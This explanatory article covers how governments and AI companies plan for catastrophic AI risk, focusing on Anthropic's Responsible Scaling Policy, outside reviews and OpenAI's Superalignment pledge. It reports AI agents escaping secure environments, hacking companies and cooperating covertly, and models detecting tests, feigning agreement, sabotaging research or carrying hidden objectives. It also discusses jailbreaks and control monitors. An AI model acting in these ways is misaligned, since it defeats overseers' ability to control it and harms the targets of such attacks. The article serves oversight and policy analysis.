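# How governments and AI companies plan for catastrophic and existential risks from AI

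## What planning for an AI catastrophe involves

Planning for an AI catastrophe is the work governments and companies do in advance to prevent or limit very large harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The results include company policies on when to hold back a model, security standards, national emergency plans and statutes. Most date from 2023 or later. They concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

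By December 2026 these models solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and work as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Early that month, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that it had found flaws in some of the encryption that keeps internet traffic private (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption*, 2026). Earlier in the year, the US government had asked both companies to limit access to new models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, 2026). Plans that people wrote before such models existed now have to work in practice.

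### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is the chance of very large, lasting harm to many people, but there is no agreed threshold for how large. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include the main American developers, cites two official definitions. Under Britain's National Risk Register, the government's ranked list of possible emergencies, an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency gives no number and refers to "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption". A bad influenza winter exceeds the British threshold for deaths but would probably not meet the American definition.

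The Forum's own threshold is severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. Before giving a risk special treatment, its members also look for other features. The model should add to the danger beyond what a search engine already does, the path from the model to the harm should be credible, even if unlikely, and the harm should be one that could happen suddenly or be irreversible.

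Existential risks are the most extreme catastrophic risks, those that could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. After an attack that kills 100,000 people, a government can investigate, rebuild and write better rules. A plan to prevent extinction has to work the first time, because nobody would be left to improve it.

### The threats

Most plans cover biological weapons, because of the fear that a model could give would-be attackers the expert advice they lack and so increase the number of people able to make such a weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. An attacker would still need equipment,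 regulated materials and some laboratory skill, and experts disagree about how much of a barrier these are. Early trials found little or no difference between novices who had a model and novices who had only the internet. A later trial found that a model helped substantially with harmless tasks used as substitutes for the real ones. The evidence is likely to stay indirect, because nobody can lawfully run such a trial with an actual weapon.

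Planning for cyberattacks can draw on real incidents. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI, mostly to speed up and multiply familiar kinds of attack. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders gain more.

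Loss of control means that people can no longer adequately restrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would require a system with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it enough access to do damage. Some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that the abilities will never develop or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet pose the risk. That judgement quickly became outdated, because agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have since reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks describe in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026).

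The last threat is extreme concentration of power, in which a person, company or government uses AI to escape the checks that other people normally provide. For example, someone inside a developer could tamper with a model by training a hidden objective into it, and so gain covert influence wherever customers use it. Researchers have trained models to follow simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether the method would work in practice, and some researchers expect ordinary security to prevent it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and none of them lists concentration of power among its main threats. This threat is more awkward to plan for than the others because the companies and governments that write the plans are also the most likely to hold the power.

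### What a plan does, and what it draws on

A plan for an AI-assisted attack on a power grid can cover prevention, preparation and response. Prevention could mean making the model refuse to help or fixing flaws in the grid's software before an attack. Preparation means having the people, powers, money and procedures in place beforehand, including spare equipment, a rehearsed chain of command and legal authority to disconnect a system. Response means cutting the attacker's access, restoring power and telling the public what happened. If prevention fails, preparation and response can greatly reduce the harm from a blackout, but they would be of very little use in a catastrophe that caused human extinction.

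Preparation also includes deciding what would count as a warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for American policymakers, recommends that government track a small set of indicators, such as how long a task AI can carry out alone and how much of AI research is automated. Each indicator would be tied to a decision point, so that officials would not have to start the debate from scratch when it changes. The briefing also recommends technical staff inside government and extra capacity that agencies can call on in a crisis.

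All of this depends on security measures, control measures and resources. Security measures stop outsiders and insiders from stealing, altering or sabotaging a model. They mainly protect the model weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. Control measures limit what an AI system can do, reveal what it is doing, or let people stop it. Examples are filters on a model's answers, restricted permissions, and monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Both kinds of measure are needed because a model can misbehave even when its weights are secure, and its owner can't switch off a stolen copy running elsewhere. The resources required include staff, equipment, computing power and the money to pay for them. Bengio and colleagues find that known spending on society's ability to absorb AI-related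 shocks is small compared with investment in AI itself.

### In proportion to expected impact

Researchers were already debating how much planning AI risks deserve when they drew up the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) at a conference in Asilomar, California. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, coordinated the work. Principle 21 calls for "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact" for AI risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones. Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number. Under Principle 23, superintelligence should benefit all of humanity, not one state or organisation.

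Expected impact is probability multiplied by harm. If an attack that would kill 2 million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, its expected impact is 2,000 deaths a year. By this measure, it deserves as much attention as an accident that is certain to kill 2,000 people. The calculation helps correct the habit of ignoring unlikely events, but it does not determine how much to spend on each risk.

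The probability is mostly guesswork. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 gets 20 expected deaths instead of 2,000, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show who is right. Very small probabilities add another difficulty. *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017) asked researchers about Principle 21, and the philosopher Patrick Lin, imagining a chance of 0.000001 percent, warned that very large harms "might break the math". Lin's figure gives an unremarkable 80 expected deaths if one counts only the eight billion people now alive, but counting everyone who might live in the future could make the risk outweigh every other item in a budget.

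Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made what seems the more damaging objection. He told Conn that attention should be proportional to the good it can do, not to the size of the risk. In the example above, a programme that costs $100 million and cuts the risk by a tenth saves 200 expected lives, at $500,000 each. If it cuts the risk by only a thousandth, it saves two, at $50 million each. The expected impact is 2,000 deaths in both cases, so a government cannot use that number alone to decide whether to fund the programme.

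A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma."

### If-then commitments

People who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is may still be able to agree on what safeguards a model would need if it had a certain dangerous capability. If-then commitments are based on this idea. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop them in 2023, explained them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises, or a regulator requires, that if a model has the capability, the safeguards will be in place, and that the company will delay the model if they are not ready. The level of capability that triggers the commitment is called a capability threshold or, in Karnofsky's word, a tripwire.

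Karnofsky's example is a model that can give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction by coaching them. The commitment applies only once a model reaches that level. The company may then offer the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined user from extracting such advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot do both, it may not release the model or even keep it. Both safeguards are needed because users can often talk a model out of its refusals (a "jailbreak"), and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Later in 2024, Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* proposed six capabilities that might deserve this sort of advance commitment.

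Much of the appeal of tying safeguards to a trigger is political. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year can anticipate safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never come is agreeing to little more than the cost of testing. The Frontier Model Forum says a clear trigger also guards against paying for safeguards too early or too late.

It is hard to know when a model has reached the threshold. The decisive experiment would give ordinary people a budget, basic equipment and the model, and then count how many of them produced a weapon. Nobody is going to run that experiment, so developers use easier substitutes, such as written questions about biology. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably well short of the threshold, but one that does well may or may not have crossed it. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices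 towards a biological weapon, and they added safeguards as a precaution. Karnofsky had suggested a similar approach in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, which was to leave a buffer and act when a model comes near the threshold. But a buffer only helps if the tests show what a model can do, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Crossing a threshold does not halt anything by itself either. The company next judges whether the remaining risk, with safeguards in place, is acceptable compared with some baseline. It can use a fixed historical level, which may put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals are less strict. If it instead measures how much its model adds to the danger that other models already pose, each release can be slightly riskier than the last, a problem that the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep".

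*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues more bluntly that if people had written such conditions in 2020, they would have included signs of deception or of a model feigning agreement with its developers' aims. Models have now shown such behaviour or come close to it, and development continues. People in 2020 might not have chosen the right conditions, but a company that writes its own thresholds can also change them as its models get close to them.

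### Bletchley and Seoul

Governments discussed catastrophic risks from AI together in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were concerned about deliberate misuse and failures of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to study the risks and develop national policies, but set no thresholds and promised no money. They also described privacy, bias and fairness in everyday uses of AI as critically important.

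The companies' promises were more specific. Sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy, holds a copy of the pledge as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would define the thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how the company planned to stay below them, including by securing unreleased model weights. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

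The companies also promised to assign "sufficient resources" to keeping these commitments. They gave no figure and left each company to decide what was sufficient. The word "commensurate" had left roughly the same discretion in 2017. The pledge was also voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed it in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. California and the European Union have since written parts of the approach into law.

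Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies. Nine of these policies included conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight included conditions for halting its development. Anthropic published the earliest policy in September 2023, before either summit.

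## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, making it the longest public record of a company revising its plans for catastrophe. The latest, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. Over the nine versions, the company dropped the policy's best-known promise, which was to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models.

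### Safety levels and a promise to stop

Anthropic modelled the 2023 version on biosafety levels, the graded rules that laboratories follow when they handle dangerous pathogens. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) was for systems that pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed some ability to act autonomously. Each level required stronger protection of the weights and stricter limits on use. Anthropic left the higher levels undefined, but promised to work out the tests for each one by the time it had models at the level below.

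Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If a model in training was about to reach ASL-3 and the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause until they were. Under this if-then commitment, the company set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results.

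Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and to leave a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, so that it would catch a model before it crossed a threshold. When it reviewed the policy's first year, it found that the latest round of tests had finished three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that the tests in one domain could not establish the buffer. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. The sixfold figure had implied more rigor than the science supported, because nobody could confidently predict what such an increase would add to a model's abilities. Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, lengthened the interval to six months and replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates.

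Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The design it had published in October 2024 called for classifiers, smaller models that check each question and answer in real time and can cut an answer off partway. Slower monitors would review the conversations afterward, with one model passing anything suspicious to a stronger one. To access the model's weights, an employee would need a stated reason, a colleague's approval and a hardware key. Fake weights would bait intruders.

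Just before the release, Anthropic had also made ASL-3 easier to meet. Version 2.2 of the policy, dated 14 May, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak is more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. Version 2.1, dated 31 March, had dropped the commitment to define each level's tests in advance.

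Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a newsletter article from the time of the release, accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises. The accusation seems fair. Anthropic complied with the policy then in force only because it had removed the requirement a few weeks earlier. On its web page about version 2.1, Anthropic announced a new commitment to re-examine the thresholds but didn't mention the commitment it replaced, which readers could find only in the detailed record of changes.

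Still, the hard requirement got the safeguards built. Anthropic says the policy acted as a "forcing function" for ASL-3 because it made many departments cooperate on difficult work they might otherwise have put off. One of the main questions about the version that followed is whether softer goals can do the same.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

The next threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, was much harder to judge. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling out this capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. On 24 February, the company replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

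Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues against that promise because what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one developer stops to build safeguards while the others carry on without any, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. This is a collective action problem, since everyone might be safer if all the companies paused, but a company that pauses alone may gain nothing and lose its influence. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" and said it was likely enough to prepare for.

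Anthropic separated the measures it will take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks every frontier developer should take, and said it could not commit to following the second set unilaterally. It also stopped listing the exact controls that future models would need, and instead says a developer should make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. This leaves room for better methods, but Anthropic admits that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument. It would like outside bodies with authority over all frontier developers to eventually judge these arguments.

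Anthropic defines catastrophe loosely, as the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It declines to adopt a numerical threshold from any law.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, welcomed the rewrite with reservations in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

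### The four thresholds

Version 3.4 has four thresholds. The table below summarizes Anthropic's own plan and its recommendation for the industry for each one. "Misaligned" describes an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. SL4 is the second-highest level on the scale that RAND, a research institute, uses for the security of model weights.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
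|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons.** A model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use one. | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. |
| **New chemical or biological weapons.** A model replaces one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response. | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires about SL4. |
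| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** Systems with wide access could carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring. | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage. |
| **Automated research.** Models fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. | Complete ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, test alignment and safeguards, and publish reviewed reports. | Reach about SL4, restrain the company's own insiders, and apply very high standards of evidence to claims that the AI is safe. |

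For known weapons, the measures Anthropic plans to take are nearly the same as those it recommends, and it expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. The two differ most for automated research, where Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to stop any employee, "up to and including the company's CEO", from misusing the models. Anthropic promises to monitor insiders extensively, but it doesn't promise that its controls will be that strong, and it says it can't guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

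### Two tests for automated research

The automated research threshold matters most because, once AI speeds up AI development, the other dangers could arrive very quickly. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress in AI has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation.

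"Dramatically" here means at double the rate. Anthropic compares the pace of progress it observes or expects with the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, measured over at least three generations of models. In its example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the models' effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling that pace means making two years of such progress in one, so effective scale would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9). Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, rather than extra staff or chips.

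Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the threshold, because progress also depends on things such as chips and the time that experiments take. Version 3.0 had left this unclear, and Anthropic corrected it in version 3.1, on 2 April. In version 3.4, Anthropic settled a further case, in which progress without AI would have slowed to half its old rate because the easy discoveries had run out, but AI doubles it again. The overall rate has not changed, so the threshold is not met. This fits the aim of catching a runaway acceleration, but it also means that a company could come to depend heavily on AI researchers without reaching the threshold.

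By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was very close to a twofold speed-up from AI. Its public report that August described the speed-up as significant but short of a doubling. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

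In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic removed most of what the evaluators had found most informative from the public version, on the grounds that it could help competitors. A day later, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

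Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days, while preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company told investors that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

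Under the policy, crossing the threshold brings forward the measures in Anthropic's own plan and can make outside review compulsory. It can also activate the promises about competitors, but only under conditions that may never hold. The policy does not require Anthropic to pause when the threshold is crossed.

### Risk Reports and their reviewers

Since version 3.0, the policy has required Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. The company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals'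 models pose the same danger anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. This requirement is a modest check on the "risk creep" that worries the Frontier Model Forum.

Anthropic first tried out a risk report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Holden Karnofsky, by then working on the company's risk assessments, was a co-author. The first full report, in February 2026, rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. Outside reviewers found it less convincing than the pilot, and METR (2026) responded in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

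The second report, published in August and 186 pages long, admitted that Anthropic had left its biological-weapon classifiers switched off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). These classifiers are central to the ASL-3 protections that the company had promised to maintain. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger may have been limited. The disclosure supports the case for Risk Reports, since outsiders might otherwise never have learned of the gap. It also shows that a company can believe a safeguard is in place while part of its traffic bypasses the safeguard.

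Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) links the change to recent security incidents, including cyberattacks by three models during internal tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its "low" risk rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. Anthropic then argues that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed a severe misalignment affecting everything a model does. If it has missed one, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The last two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats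 and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude is not an independent reviewer because the report assesses its own safety.

In October, three METR researchers examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk in July was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that the company withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than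 the public evidence suggested.

METR's agreement therefore depends mostly on the claim that the models' capabilities are limited, which becomes less reliable as models get stronger. Three weeks after the review, Anthropic told investors that it expected its future models to speed up research dramatically. If METR is right, the "low" rating for July is little evidence about the risk from those models, because safeguards and alignment methods would have to provide the assurance that limited capabilities provided before.

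Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication or remove passages. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but an independent reviewer should not have to depend on the goodwill of the company under review.

The policy sets stricter terms for a full external review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They see a nearly complete report and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. Anthropic must commission such a review if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold. The Trust can also request one. It is not entirely clear how the first of these triggers applies now, because in its 10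 November filing Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of future models while judging that its newest released model fell short. The next Risk Report, due by about mid-February 2027, should show how Anthropic interprets the requirement.

### Planning with limited resources: the Frontier Safety Roadmap

The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals with target dates. Anthropic promises to grade its own progress publicly and to avoid weakening a goal merely because it can't meet it. The Roadmap is useful evidence about planning in general because Anthropic had to choose publicly between safety projects that compete for the same resources.

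The clearest example is the "moonshot" security work, which explores unusual ways to protect models from the world's best-resourced attackers. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of launching such projects by 1 April, and its *Previous goals* records that it chose two. The first was a very small-scale trial of extreme security, with isolated networks, narrow channels for remote connections and matching physical protection. Anthropic was to list the components it needed and make a preliminary estimate of the cost and time by 15 May. The second was a way to sign a model's outputs so that anyone checking them could tell which weights had produced them, which would make it much easier to catch an attacker who secretly altered or replaced a model. The deadline for a prototype was 30 September.

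On 5 May, ten days before the first deadline, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September as well. It had decided to put the resources into a long list of ordinary security improvements, which it calls "leveling up across the board". It expected this work to improve safety more, since attackers look for the weakest point. After early discussions, the company also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

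This was probably a sensible decision, because extreme protection for one part of a system achieves little if an intruder can get in through an unpatched laptop. But it shows how preparation for the worst attackers gets postponed, since work on more common threats produces results sooner. The harm from postponing is also hard to see. If isolated networks take two years to build, a delay of four and a half months matters only if an attack comes in the last four and a half months before they are ready, and nobody can know that in advance.

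Anthropic reported the results on 19 October. It had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to learn how much extreme security would reduce productivity, though the update gives no figure. It had also made the inventory of controls and begun using some of them. It had not concentrated on the physical security in the plan, again "in favor of other work", and it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal. Despite its doubts in May, it now planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. This is a much smaller step than isolating all of its research, but a preliminary study had apparently made isolation look more practical.

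The signing project went better. Anthropic built a prototype that works on its live systems, and it now signs all the text its models produce internally. So far the signing has caught one rare and harmless fault.

Another goal was to find jailbreaks more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays people to report them. Anthropic tested an automated system on eight questions from the programme against three generations of its biological-weapon classifiers, giving 24 combinations. The system matched the best human submission in one and beat it in the other 23. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic declared the goal complete nearly three months early. The result is good news for testing, but it also suggests that an attacker with a comparable model could find jailbreaks quickly.

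Anthropic only partly met its alignment goal. By 1 October it was to check a representative sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how the model should behave, and to test its own alignment arguments thoroughly. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It tested the arguments less extensively than it had intended. On 19 October it retired the goal while it considers more effective ones, and kept only a promise to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying models trained on a new one. METR published its criticism of the company's alignment evidence the next day. Dropping an unproductive check may be reasonable, but Anthropic was left without a dated alignment goal when outside reviewers considered alignment its weakest area.

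Five goals are still due:

- by 15 December 2026, a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies
- by 1 January 2027, a system that investigates attempted misuse with little or no human involvement, beginning with cyberattacks
- by 1 January 2027, central records of all critical AI development at the company, which AI will search for signs of sabotage or theft
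- by 15 January 2027, a policy framework for governing the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why Anthropic decided against publishing one
- by 1 July 2027, a strong majority of the ordinary security improvements, to which Anthropic has added the physical security of data centres.

Anthropic had thought that automated research might arrive "as soon as early 2027" and expected to have met most of its goals by then. It declared the threshold met in November 2026, when the misuse investigations and central records were unfinished, the security improvements were not due for almost eight months, and the alignment goal had been removed. The Roadmap has no rule for reaching the threshold before the goals are met. Under the 2023 policy, unfinished safeguards would have been a reason to stop.

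### Whether one company can pause alone

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, described in an appendix to the current policy. The first is when the company has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy any major safety improvement that a rival makes at reasonable cost, though this may not involve a delay.

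These promises don't cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them has weak safeguards. One careless competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both promises. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic deliberately left this case out because it is the one the collective-action argument is about.

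The strength of the argument depends on how rivals respond to a pause. Suppose a pause by Anthropic removes a 1 percentage point chance of catastrophe, but a less careful company takes the lead and adds 2 points. The pause has then increased the overall risk. If that company would have built the same models a month later anyway, its lead might add only a tenth of a point, and the pause would be well worth making. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of this effect. It also treats the loss of Anthropic's influence as bad for the public, which the company has an obvious interest in believing.

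There is some tension here with Anthropic's own theory of how it does good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei argues that rivals copy Anthropic's responsible practices once they start losing recruits over them. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that people underestimate its strength. If so, a pause by Anthropic might also put pressure on others. Amodei could reply that rivals will copy an easy practice, such as publishing a report, much sooner than one that makes them lose their position. He also considers a general pause undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he concedes that being in the lead "also accelerates the field", so staying at the frontier adds risk too.

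Whether Anthropic broke a promise is a separate question from whether it had good reasons to. The company had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might loosen key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. But it had also called the policy a public commitment, and the point of a public commitment is that the company keeps it even when that is inconvenient. By Anthropic's own account, the situation that justified the change had not yet occurred. Anthropic withdrew the promise openly and explained why, which is better than quietly ignoring it, but it did so just as its models were becoming difficult to clear.

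Critics have since shifted their attention from the policy's wording to the company's conduct. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic began selling shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement condemning the risks the company was taking. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the same organisation, reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed the statement. The sale raised more than $81 billion. The money makes delays easier for Anthropic to afford, but its new public shareholders may object to them.

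The strongest version of the argument, that a company cannot slow down unless its rivals do, is difficult to defend after the events of autumn 2026. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It was not obvious that either of the two promises to delay applied.

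A pause on general release mainly reduces the risk of misuse by customers. Anthropic can still train new models and use them for its own research, where, according to its policy, misaligned AI would have the best opportunity for sabotage. A pause in training, which the 2023 policy would have required, would reduce that danger more, but it would also make Anthropic much more likely to lose its position at the frontier.

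## OpenAI's computing pledge and the question of how much to spend

A company that keeps training new models can still devote more resources to making them safe. In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised this work a share of its computing power: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

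The plan needed a lot of compute because the team meant to build an AI system about as good as a person at alignment research, then run it on vast numbers of chips. OpenAI admitted that it had no way to steer a superintelligent system, which it thought could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months, when both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Six people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never got anything close to the promised amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published one well-known experiment, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that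 the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. The sources also disagreed about the cause of the shortage. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost much of his influence. Another said it had existed from the start. Leike publicly confirmed the shortage, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

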